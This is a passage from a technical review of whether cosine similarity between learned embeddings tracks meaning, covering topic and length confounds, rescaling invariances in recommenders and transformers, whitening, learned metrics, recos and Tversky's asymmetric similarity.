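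An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much a model can learn from shared topic alone. They trained SimCSE on three kinds of NLI pair, using 134,000 pairs each time, and treated the two sentences in a pair as a match even when one contradicted the other.

| Pairs treated as matches | ρ on the STS Benchmark development set |
|---|---|
| Second sentence must be true | 0.841 |
| Second sentence might be true | 0.826 |
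| Second sentence must be false | 0.775 |

A model trained to place sentences close to their contradictions still ranked sentence pairs by similarity nearly as well as one trained on true statements. This is probably because a sentence and its contradiction usually describe the same scene, and STS ratings depend mostly on whether two sentences share a scene. A high STS score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder distinguishes a claim from its denial. Using contradictions as hard negatives, which pushes them apart, raised the score only from 0.849 to 0.862, though it may matter a great deal for sentences that differ in truth.

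Gao and colleagues think it may also help that the sentences in the "must be true" pairs share fewer words, presumably because the model can't find the partner just by matching words. The word overlap in these pairs is 39%, compared with 60% in a set of duplicate questions from the website Quora. Training on the Quora questions gave 0.818.

In some training sets, sentences count as similar if they share a topic. Reimers and Gurevych trained one version of Sentence-BERT on Wikipedia, treating two sentences as similar if they came from the same section of an article. In one matching pair, one sentence was about a broadcaster called Arnold joining a BBC drama company in 1988, and the other was about Arnold gaining media attention in 2012. Neither sentence implies the other. The trained model picked the sentence from the same section in about 80% of new cases.

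People often want a similarity score to reflect topic. A search for whether coffee harms the heart, for example, should return articles that argue either way. As Cao notes, MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, leans towards retrieval, classification and clustering, and seven of its eight task types rely on similarity between embeddings. Developers who choose models by their MTEB score have little incentive to make the embeddings of a claim and its denial less similar. An encoder chosen this way can mislead someone who uses it to check whether an answer is correct.

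Training on a stricter kind of similarity helps, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. Reimers and Gurevych used pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which raters scored as similar only if both the claim and the reasoning matched. When the training data covered all three subjects, the cosine between Sentence-BERT vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.741, close to the 0.748 for a BERT model that read both arguments together. When they trained on two subjects and tested on the third, the correlations fell to 0.507 for Sentence-BERT and 0.572 for BERT. Sentence-BERT had to summarise each unfamiliar argument in a single vector without seeing the other, and evidently lost some of the details that mattered.

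### Text length

The cosine between two texts can also depend on their length. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average cosine between comments at each length.

| Model | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, averaged tokens | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The third model, all-mpnet-base-v2, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. If longer comments really had more in common, because they have room to cover more of the same subjects, all three models should show the rise.

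Averaging explains at least part of the rise in cosine with length for DeBERTa, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is particular to each one. If the particular parts were unrelated, a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words would become about 0.993 at 150. The actual figure is lower, as one would expect when the words of a comment share a topic, which averaging doesn't cancel. BGE was trained for sentence similarity and its cosine rises more, so such training doesn't reliably remove the effect.

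The effect is large enough to create false findings. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa's cosines to measure how alike the comments in two political forums were. It found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. The reported shift was 0.0081, but cutting the same comments at 150 words instead of 10 changes the average cosine by 0.064, about eight times as much.

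Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. To see how much length mattered, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

Subtracting the average vector, which helps with anisotropy, did not solve the problem. DeBERTa's average cosine still varied with length, falling from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40 and rising to 0.321 at 150. Comparing only comments of similar length worked better. Liu and Shu divided the comments into five length bands, computed the average cosine within each and averaged the five results. The difference between the groups was then no longer statistically significant with any of the three models.

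Length can also matter through the training pairs. *SIFTER* (2023) cites a finding from *ESimCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) that SimCSE tends to treat sentences of equal length as similar. Unsupervised SimCSE pairs each sentence with itself, so the two copies always have the same length, while other sentences usually differ. The model can therefore use length to help identify pairs during training, although length has nothing to do with meaning. ESimCSE prevents this by repeating some words in one copy, which changes its length but hardly changes its content. It scores higher than SimCSE on sentence similarity.

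## Is the cosine between learned vectors well defined?

A cosine can track meaning only if it is well defined. Suppose we change a model's vectors and adjust its other weights so that its outputs stay exactly the same. If the cosines change, we cannot use the model's behaviour to decide which ones are right.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that some recommender systems allow this rescaling. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. People often use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure the items' similarity, although training never involved that comparison.

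### One set of predictions, many cosines

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have the vectors (6, 2) and (6, −2). The predicted scores, which are dot products, are 8 and 4 for the first user and 4 and 8 for the second. Then suppose we stretch one axis of the item vectors by a factor of 3 and shrink the same axis of the user vectors by a factor of 3.

| Stretch | Item vectors | User vectors | Cosine of the items |
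|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (6, 2), (6, −2) | 0 |
| First axis | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (2, 2), (2, −2) | 0.8 |
| Second axis | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (6, ⅔), (6, −⅔) | −0.8 |

The vectors in all three rows give the same predicted scores, but the items look unrelated in the first row, very similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Stretching the first axis by a factor s makes the cosine between the items (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), so choosing s can produce any value between −1 and 1. The cosine between the two users also changes, from 0.8 in the first row to 0 in the second and 0.98 in the third.

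The same works for any number of users and items. Let the rows of P be the user vectors and the rows of Q the item vectors, so that PQᵀ contains all the predicted scores. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

(PD⁻¹)(QD)ᵀ = PD⁻¹DQᵀ = PQᵀ

Stretching the axes unevenly changes the cosines, but rotating both sets of vectors together or stretching all axes equally does not.

### Two ways to penalise large numbers

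Whether training settles the scaling depends on the regulariser, a penalty that discourages large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common ones. They started from a matrix X that records which users chose which items, and approximated it by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. The two training objectives are

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

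Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first objective depends only on the product ABᵀ, so rescaling A and B in opposite ways doesn't affect it. The second penalises the sizes of the user and item vectors separately, so rescaling can change its value.

In the example with two users and two items, the second penalty is 84 for the original vectors, 36 after stretching the first axis and about 93 after stretching the second. The lowest penalty for any vectors that give the same scores is 32, reached with item vectors (√6, √2) and (√6, −√2), whose cosine is 0.5. Steck and colleagues show that the solution to the second objective is unique apart from rotations, so its cosines are well defined.

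But a unique cosine can still depend on an arbitrary choice. If X is the table of scores in the example, their solution gives the items a cosine of 4/(8 − λ) for any penalty strength λ up to 4. The same data therefore give a cosine close to 0.5 when λ is tiny, 0.67 when λ is 2, and 1 when λ is 4. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second objective's scaling is a good one for measuring similarity.

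### When every item resembles only itself

The first objective allows an extreme result when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. Its solution has the form

ABᵀ = VWVᵀ

where V is a square matrix whose rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and W is diagonal. The entries of W are 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where the σᵢ are the singular values of X. We are free to divide W between A and B as we like.

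If all of W is assigned to A, then B = V, and the cosine between any two different items is 0, whatever the users chose. If all of W is assigned to B instead, the cosine can be nonzero. In the two-item example with λ = 16, the entries of W are 0.9 and 0.5, and the cosine between the items is 0 with the first division and 0.53 with the second.

Steck and colleagues point out that when B = V, cosine and dot product rank the items in the same order for each user, and only the cosines between items are useless. Testing the recommendations therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

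The item vectors can't all be at right angles when there are fewer dimensions than items, so Steck and colleagues ran a simulation. They randomly assigned 1,000 items to five clusters and generated choices for 20,000 users with different preferences among the clusters. They then learned 50-dimensional vectors with each objective and plotted the cosines between items. Three reasonable rescalings of the first solution produced very different patterns of cosines, and the second objective produced yet another. They compared the patterns visually and did not measure how well each version recovered the true clusters.

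One of their remedies is to compare predictions instead of vectors. The predicted scores depend only on the product, so rescaling can't affect them. In the small example, the first item's scores are (8, 4) and the second's are (4, 8), so their cosine is 0.8 in every row of the table.

### From linear models to neural networks

The proof covers only linear factorisation, in which the prediction is a product of matrices. Steck and colleagues write that they "expect" deep models to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different regularisers, each favouring its own scaling. This is plausible, but they neither prove it nor test it on a deep model.

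Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, took two small image-classification networks, multiplied the vectors in a hidden layer of each by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the final classifier's weights by the inverse. One network was a two-layer model for handwritten digits. The other was a convolutional network that classified 68% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs. Both networks made exactly the same predictions after the change as before.

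| Network | Average change in cosine | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | Neighbours replaced, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.133 | 0.721 | about 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.723 | about 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, more uneven stretch | 0.081 | 0.63 | about 2.3 |

The overlap uses the Jaccard index to compare each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The index is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If m of the ten neighbours stay, the index is m/(20 − m), so a value of 0.72 means that about 8.4 stay and 1.6 change. About 16% of the neighbours therefore changed in the digits network, not roughly 28% as Cain writes.

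In the last row, the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. The nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the images, but almost eight of the ten nearest neighbours stayed on the list. Rescaling can therefore change cosines while keeping most of the neighbours the same, though a matrix chosen to disrupt them might replace many more.

These experiments confirm that the freedom exists in a hidden layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier. Cain chose the matrices, so the experiments don't show that training picks a scaling at random. Cain also notes that the normalisation layers and residual connections of transformers may limit the possible changes.

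### Does unit length remove the freedom?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result for models trained on dot products but argues that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. It proposes requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training. This would rule out an uneven stretch, which would change the vectors' lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the cosine already divides by the lengths.

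The proof has a gap. If a stretch multiplies axis i by sᵢ and every item vector b keeps its length of 1, then

Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1) bᵢ² = 0

for every item. Bouhsine concludes that each item must have a zero on every axis that the stretch changes. But some terms can be positive and others negative, so they can cancel.

In the earlier example, the two items scaled to length 1 are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Multiplying the first axis by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 changes them to (0.949, 0.316) and (0.949, −0.316). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8.

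The result does hold if we add a third item at (1, 0), because its length stays at 1 only if the first axis doesn't change, and then the second can't change either. In general, the result holds if the items are varied enough, which in k dimensions means that k of them have linearly independent squared coordinates. A large vocabulary would normally meet this condition.

But Bouhsine considers only stretches along the existing axes. A dot-product model also allows changes that mix the axes, as long as the other set of vectors undergoes the opposite change. To rule out every such change that alters angles, a unit-length requirement needs at least k(k + 1)/2 sufficiently varied items, where k is the number of coordinates. A table the size of LLaMA-2's, with 32,000 word vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, has far more than 4,096 vectors but far fewer than the 8.4 million needed. Requiring unit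 length for the word vectors alone would therefore still allow some changes to the angles between them.

One of Bouhsine's figures also contains an error, though it doesn't affect the main argument. The figure applies the same stretch to two item vectors and shows their dot product as unchanged. But doubling the first axis and halving the second turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which raises their dot product from 0 to 3.75. The dot product between a user and an item does stay the same when the two undergo opposite stretches.

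The argument is strongest for sentence encoders with contrastive training, because their loss is computed from the cosines between their own vectors. The cosine is the output of these models, so any change that preserves their outputs also preserves the cosines. The argument applies less directly to models that match captions with pictures, because their loss usually compares captions with pictures rather than with other captions.

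A cosine can be well defined without tracking similarity of meaning. For example, a model trained to give texts of equal length a high cosine would have well-defined cosines, but they would measure similarity in length.

### Which changes leave GPT-2 unchanged?

GPT-2 keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Before each attention or feed-forward block, LayerNorm shifts and scales a copy of this vector so that its coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The block computes an update from that copy and adds it to the original vector. The hidden states that researchers compare are mostly snapshots of the residual stream.

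LayerNorm divides each vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, so stretching the residual stream unevenly changes what the model computes. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) each have a standard deviation of 0.71. Tripling the first coordinate raises the first vector's standard deviation to 1.5 and doesn't affect the second's. LayerNorm then divides the first vector by about twice as much as before and the second by the same amount. The weights that follow are the same for every token, so they can't undo a change that differs between tokens.

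Other changes to the model preserve both its output and the cosine. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies rotations that leave the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that we can reorder GPT-2's coordinates but can't flip their signs independently. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows how to multiply the whole residual stream by a different positive number at each layer if we also rescale the skip connection around each block.

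#### Adding a constant

One change to the residual stream that does affect the cosine is adding the same number to all of a vector's coordinates. LayerNorm subtracts that number again before any block uses the vector, so we could add 7 to every number in GPT-2's position embeddings without changing any of its predictions.

Adding a constant to every coordinate of two vectors can change their cosine. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding 7 to every coordinate gives (8, 6, 8, 6) and (8, 8, 6, 6), whose dot product is 196 and whose squared lengths are both 200, so their cosine is 0.98. If we instead add 7 to one and subtract 7 from the other, which is possible when they occupy different positions in the text, the cosine is −0.98.

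Adding a constant to every coordinate can also reverse which of two pairs has the higher cosine. The vectors (5, −5, 5, −5) and (1, −1, 1, −1) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Adding 7 to every coordinate lowers it to 0.89, while the two vectors that started at right angles have a cosine of 0.98 after the same change.

The solution is to subtract the average of each vector's own coordinates before computing the cosine. Subtracting a layer's average vector instead would remove a constant shared by all tokens, but not one that depends on position. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, includes a function that centres the weights that write to the residual stream. Two researchers studying the same GPT-2 could therefore report different cosines if only one of them used this function.

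#### A check against SliceGPT

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) studied the same question because they wanted to compress language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices. To do this, they first needed to rotate the models' vectors without changing the outputs. They proved this is possible when the normalisation step only divides each vector by its length, as in RMSNorm, which LLaMA-2 uses. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so multiplying the weights on either side by the rotation and its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged.

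Their theorem covers rotations and reflections, which preserve every cosine, but not uneven stretches, which change the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors. This agrees with the analysis of GPT-2. RMSNorm also doesn't subtract the average, so adding a constant to LLaMA-2's residual stream would change its predictions.

Ashkboos and colleagues first convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm so that they can treat it in the same way. They build the subtraction of the average into the matrices that write to the residual stream, and move LayerNorm's learned factors into the matrices that read from it. The converted model gives the same outputs, but its hidden states no longer have a component along the all-ones vector. So for intermediate layers, the cosine between centred vectors stays the same under all the changes considered here, while the raw cosine in GPT-2 does not.

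Rotating the vectors can remove the benefit of corrections that treat each coordinate separately. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's vectors to eliminate outlier coordinates, which spreads their contents over many coordinates without changing any cosine. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an uncorrelated one has a variance of 1. Standardisation, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, reduces the influence of the first. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 5, so the same division changes no cosine. The benefit of standardisation therefore depends on the axes that training happened to produce.

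#### After the final LayerNorm

The vectors that come out of GPT-2's final LayerNorm can be rescaled in much the same way as the recommender's, because the model uses them only in dot products with the stored token vectors. If we triple LayerNorm's learned factor and bias for one coordinate and divide the same coordinate of every stored vector by 3, all the scores stay the same.

One obstacle to this in GPT-2 is that the model uses the same matrix for the stored output vectors and the tokens' starting vectors, so dividing a column by 3 would also change the input. Keeping two separate copies, known as untying the embeddings, removes the obstacle without changing what the model computes. The SliceGPT conversion also needs separate copies, because it centres the input matrix but moves the last LayerNorm's factors into the output matrix.

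Cosines taken after GPT-2's final LayerNorm therefore depend on a scaling that the model's predictions don't determine.

BERT's last layer doesn't have this obstacle, because a separate weight matrix multiplies the output of its final LayerNorm before BERT predicts a hidden word. We can shrink a coordinate's LayerNorm factor and bias and enlarge the matching weights in that matrix without changing the input vectors. Doing this to the unusually large factors and biases that Kovaleva and colleagues found would change the cosines but not the predictions.

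#### Inside an attention head

The vectors inside an attention head are less well defined than the hidden states around them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that attention uses only the dot products between queries and keys. In ordinary attention, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose without changing the attention weights. This can change the cosine between two keys but doesn't affect the residual stream.

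Many newer models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates to encode position, which restricts the possible changes. But we can still scale each pair by a different amount, so the cosines remain undetermined. Yao and colleagues cite KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some stored keys according to their cosine similarity. With KeyDiff, two versions of a model that compute the same function could discard keys for different tokens.

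### Choosing a geometry for the output vectors

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes a general class of changes to a language model's vectors that leave its output probabilities unchanged. Let λ be the final vector for a context and γ the stored vector for a possible next token. The probabilities depend on the dot products λᵀγ. Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ preserves these dot products for any invertible matrix A, including one that mixes the axes.

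The scores don't depend on A, so we can compare two contexts by correlating their scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary. This correlation is well defined, but it measures whether the contexts lead to similar predictions. "She fed the" and "they repealed the" would have a low correlation if different words were likely to follow, although "the" means the same in both.

Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, which makes independent concepts perpendicular. A word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman are independent in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues arrive at γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors. This amounts to whitening the vectors before taking their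 dot product, and the matrix A cancels out. For context vectors, the matching cosine is exactly the correlation between their scores. The choice of inner product isn't unique, because the condition leaves one free number per dimension, which Park and colleagues have no principle for setting. In tests with 27 concepts, the ordinary dot product already made most independent concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, and the causal one improved on it. In Gemma-2B, only the causal one worked. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives some support, since its method found no coherent features in output vectors without whitening. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not, which would make them weak evidence that the geometry reflects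 meaning. Park and colleagues also don't address intermediate layers, where most contextual embeddings come from.

### Does the freedom matter for a trained model?

If the cosines can change while the function the model computes stays the same, they depend on the weights and how training produced them, as well as on that function. One could reply that other possible weights are irrelevant because training produces one particular model, with one set of cosines. Yao and colleagues agree that the geometry of that model is a fact about it. But anyone who draws a more general conclusion should show that the cosines are stable across training runs with different random starting values, and Yao and colleagues say that researchers rarely do this.

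Schiekiera and colleagues found that cosines between hidden states match closely across different models, which would be very unlikely if each model had learned an unrelated geometry. The match may come partly from similar training methods, though, and it doesn't show how much the cosines would vary if someone trained the same model twice.

Sentence-BERT shows that a cosine can be informative even when the training objective doesn't determine it. In the version trained as a classifier, the classifier takes the sentence vectors u and v and the difference |u − v| as inputs. Stretching one axis of u and v by 3 also stretches that axis of |u − v| by 3, and dividing the matching weights by 3 cancels the effect. BERT's final LayerNorm could produce this stretch. Training could therefore have ended with the same classifications but very different cosines, yet the cosines it produced tracked human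 similarity ratings well.

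## Do other measures on the same vectors do better?

When cosine matches human ratings poorly, either the vectors lack the relevant information or cosine doesn't capture it. A different measure on the same vectors can help only in the second case. Pythia gives "broke" the same vector in "He broke the promise" and "He broke the vase", so no measure could tell the two uses apart. LLaMA3-70B's vectors matched the SimLex-999 ratings better when compared by rank correlation than by cosine, so they held information that cosine didn't capture. Some alternative measures are also trained on human ratings, so their better scores may come more from the ratings than from the model.

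### Whitening

Whitening goes further than standardisation and makes the vectors vary equally in every direction, not only along each coordinate. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, apply it to sentence vectors as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a large set of sentence vectors.
2. Factor Σ into UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each.
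3. Replace each vector x with (x − μ)UΛ^(−1/2), which divides its component along each direction by the standard deviation there.
4. Compute the cosine between the new vectors.

Writing x′ for x − μ and y′ for y − μ, the result is

x′Σ⁻¹y′ᵀ / √(x′Σ⁻¹x′ᵀ × y′Σ⁻¹y′ᵀ)

Cosine after whitening uses the usual formula with a different dot product, one that gives less weight to directions along which the vectors vary more. Suppose the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The centred vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

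Cosine similarity after whitening doesn't change when all the original vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix, because the covariance changes to match. The causal inner product has the same property for output vectors. However, the whitened score depends on which sentences are used to estimate the covariance.

Su and colleagues argue that the cosine formula assumes perpendicular axes with equal units, and that evenly spread vectors probably meet this condition. They call the argument heuristic. Whitening gives every direction equal variance, but this doesn't make every direction equally important for meaning. A direction along which sentences hardly differ may contain mostly noise, which whitening amplifies. Su and colleagues therefore also tried keeping only the directions with the most variance. With 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the average score stayed about the same and the vectors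 needed a third of the storage.

*WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on four models. It averaged each sentence's token vectors in the first and last layers, and computed Spearman correlations with human ratings on seven datasets. One of these, SICK, contains relatedness ratings.

| Model | Average, raw | Average, whitened | SICK, raw | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
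| BERT | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| RoBERTa | 0.595 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.596 |
| DistilBERT | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.638 | 0.583 |
| LaBSE | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.633 |

Whitening mainly helps models that were not trained to compare sentences. LaBSE, which was trained to place translations of a sentence close together, gains almost nothing on average. In the results of Su and colleagues, whitening with a covariance computed from NLI sentences raises Sentence-BERT's average slightly, from 0.750 to 0.768.

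The SICK score falls in all four models, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. This may be partly due to the sentences used to compute the covariance. When Su and colleagues used the sentences of each test set, without their ratings, BERT's score on the STS Benchmark rose from 0.590 to 0.713, while its SICK score fell from 0.638 to 0.606. With NLI sentences, the STS Benchmark score rose only to 0.682, but the SICK score barely changed. Keeping only 109 dimensions then raised the SICK score to 0.665. This suggests that the discarded directions were mostly noise for that dataset, although Su and colleagues chose 109 by looking at the scores.

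Whitening needs only one pass over a collection of sentences and one matrix multiplication per vector. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) builds whitening into training, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples for language models.

### Learning the measure from human ratings

Whitening derives its dot product from the spread of the vectors alone. Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing in context*, fit theirs to human judgements. They learn a matrix B and score two words by

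cos(Ba, Bb) = (Ba · Bb) / (‖Ba‖ ‖Bb‖)

If B is the identity matrix, this measure is the ordinary cosine. Whitening centred vectors is equivalent to choosing a different B. Here, training adjusts B to bring the scores close to people's ratings.

The ratings cover 2,418 pairs of words from the same category, such as two birds or two items of clothing. About 30 people rated each pair from 1 to 7, giving "coat" and "jacket" 6.4 on average and "hat" and "overalls" 1.5. Apallius de Vos and colleagues tested B on pairs left out of training, then on WordSim-353 and the noun pairs of SimLex-999. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation of human ratings with the ordinary cosine, then with the measure that uses B.

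| Model | Left-out pairs | SimLex-999 nouns | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.111 → 0.407 | 0.172 → 0.384 | 0.267 → 0.519 |
| GPT-2 | 0.242 → 0.504 | 0.520 → 0.513 | 0.709 → 0.676 |
| word2vec | 0.379 → 0.446 | 0.452 → 0.457 | 0.700 → 0.632 |
| GloVe | 0.377 → 0.477 | 0.376 → 0.392 | 0.578 → 0.558 |

The gains on left-out pairs are hard to interpret. The training pairs contain only 198 different words, and the left-out pairs use the same words. For BERT, B has about 590,000 entries, enough in principle to move each word to any position, even if the original vectors were random. Training on the other pairs could then place "coat" near "jacket" without using any information about coats from BERT's vectors. Small training steps and early stopping limit this, but the paper doesn't repeat the experiment with random vectors to show how much of the gain would remain.

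SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 provide a better test because they contain many new words. B helps BERT a great deal on these tests. It hardly helps the other models, and it lowers all three of their WordSim-353 scores. BERT's vectors evidently contain information about similarity that their raw cosine doesn't capture. But BERT started from a very low score, and averaging its vectors over many sentences gives about 0.5 on all of SimLex-999 with an ordinary cosine and no ratings.

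A gain from supervision shows that a linear map can extract something from the vectors that matches human judgments, but not that the model itself arranges words by similarity. Unless the map also works on new words, we may learn little about the model from it.

### Comparing the order of the coordinates

Cosine stays between −1 and 1 because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two lengths. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, starts from a tighter limit. If we may rearrange the coordinates of two vectors, their dot product is largest when both lists run from smallest to largest. Dividing by this maximum gives a measure called recos:

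recos(u, v) = (u · v) / |u↑ · v↕|

Here u↑ is u with its coordinates sorted in ascending order, and v↕ is v sorted in ascending order if u · v is positive and in descending order if u · v is negative. Two vectors with a positive dot product score 1 whenever their coordinates rank in the same order, even if the vectors point in different directions.

In Ai's example, three judges score four candidates. The first judge gives (1, 5.5, 2, 4), the second (1, 8.5, 2, 4) and the third (2, 5.5, 1, 4). The first two rank the candidates identically, while the third swaps the bottom two. The first judge's scores have a cosine of 0.98 with each of the other judges' scores, but a recos of 1 with the second's and 0.98 with the third's.

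Ai tested recos on 11 models with the same seven datasets. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

| Model | Cosine | recos | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.6491 | 0.6493 | 0.0002 |
| FastText | 0.6494 | 0.6519 | 0.0025 |
| GloVe | 0.6143 | 0.6180 | 0.0037 |
| BERT | 0.7552 | 0.7565 | 0.0013 |
| SGPT | 0.6978 | 0.6983 | 0.0005 |
| DPR | 0.6001 | 0.6066 | 0.0065 |
| E5 | 0.7007 | 0.7018 | 0.0011 |
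| BGE | 0.4831 | 0.4839 | 0.0008 |
| GTE | 0.8141 | 0.8151 | 0.0010 |
| SPECTER | 0.6008 | 0.6056 | 0.0048 |
| CLIP | 0.6761 | 0.6857 | 0.0096 |

(The BERT in this table is probably a version trained on sentences, since averaging the original model's last layer gives about 0.55.)

Recos beat cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations of model and dataset, but the gain was tiny, averaging 0.0029. With a gain of that size, recos ranks two sentence pairs in the same order as people did about once more in every 800 comparisons than cosine does.

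The formula suggests why. Recos divides the cosine of u and v by the absolute value of the cosine between the same vectors with their coordinates sorted. Two embeddings with hundreds of coordinates usually contain a similar spread of values, so the cosine between the sorted vectors is close to 1 and dividing by it changes little.

GloVe gains more than E5, BGE or GTE, although Ai concludes that more sophisticated models benefit more. The three models that gain most are CLIP, which matches pictures with captions; DPR, which finds passages that answer questions; and SPECTER, which compares scientific papers. A specialised training task may therefore matter more than sophistication.

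Unlike the cosine, recos depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the vectors of a model such as LLaMA-2 can leave its predictions and cosines unchanged while changing how the coordinates rank by size. Ai acknowledges that the meaning of this ranking is unclear when the axes have no particular significance. Sorting the coordinates also takes extra time, which adds up in a search over billions of vectors.

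### Breaking a cosine into parts

Another approach keeps cosine similarity and tries to explain its value. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whiten the vectors and then rotate them with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Once two vectors are scaled to length 1, their cosine is the sum of the products of their values on each axis. The rotation doesn't change this sum, but it gives each word large values on only a few axes, and people can often name an axis from the words that score highest on it.

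In GloVe, for example, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a whitened cosine of 0.485. An axis for the spectrum contributes 0.296 of this, one for chemistry 0.030, and one for function words 0.022. The other 297 axes together add 0.137. "Light" has a large value on a boxing axis, presumably because of "light heavyweight", but "ultraviolet" doesn't, so that axis adds little to their similarity.

The method also works on contextual embeddings. For "ultraviolet" and "light" in the same sentence, an axis for light contributes 0.388 to the cosine of 0.699 in Pythia-160m, but only 0.186 to the cosine of 0.576 in GPT-2. Yamagiwa and colleagues found more than 100 axes with matching content across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia, although they ran ICA on each model separately. The axes from principal component analysis didn't match this way.

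A breakdown like this could show that a high score comes from shared function words or some other irrelevant property. It can't make the score match human judgments better than whitening alone does, and it explains the whitened cosine, not the raw one. Someone has to name the axes by hand, and some axes have no clear meaning. The calculation takes several hours for GloVe's 400,000 words.

### Similarity that depends on direction and context

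Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that distances between points are a poor model of how people judge similarity. One objection is that people's judgments depend on the order in which two things are compared. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 people rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the names in opposite orders. On average, they gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

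Tversky explains this with the contrast model, which describes objects by sets of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The function f measures how much a set of features stands out. The three sets are the features a and b share, those only a has, and those only b has. When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so its distinctive features get more weight than b's (α > β).

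Suppose the shared features of North Korea and China have a weight of 6, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 8, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5.

A symmetric score must give both questions the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong, however good the vectors are. This applies to cosine, whitening, recos and the learned metric, whose designers require symmetry and count it as an advantage. Tversky does, however, accept that symmetry holds in many situations and is a useful approximation in others, and his contrast model predicts it when people judge how similar two things are "to each other".

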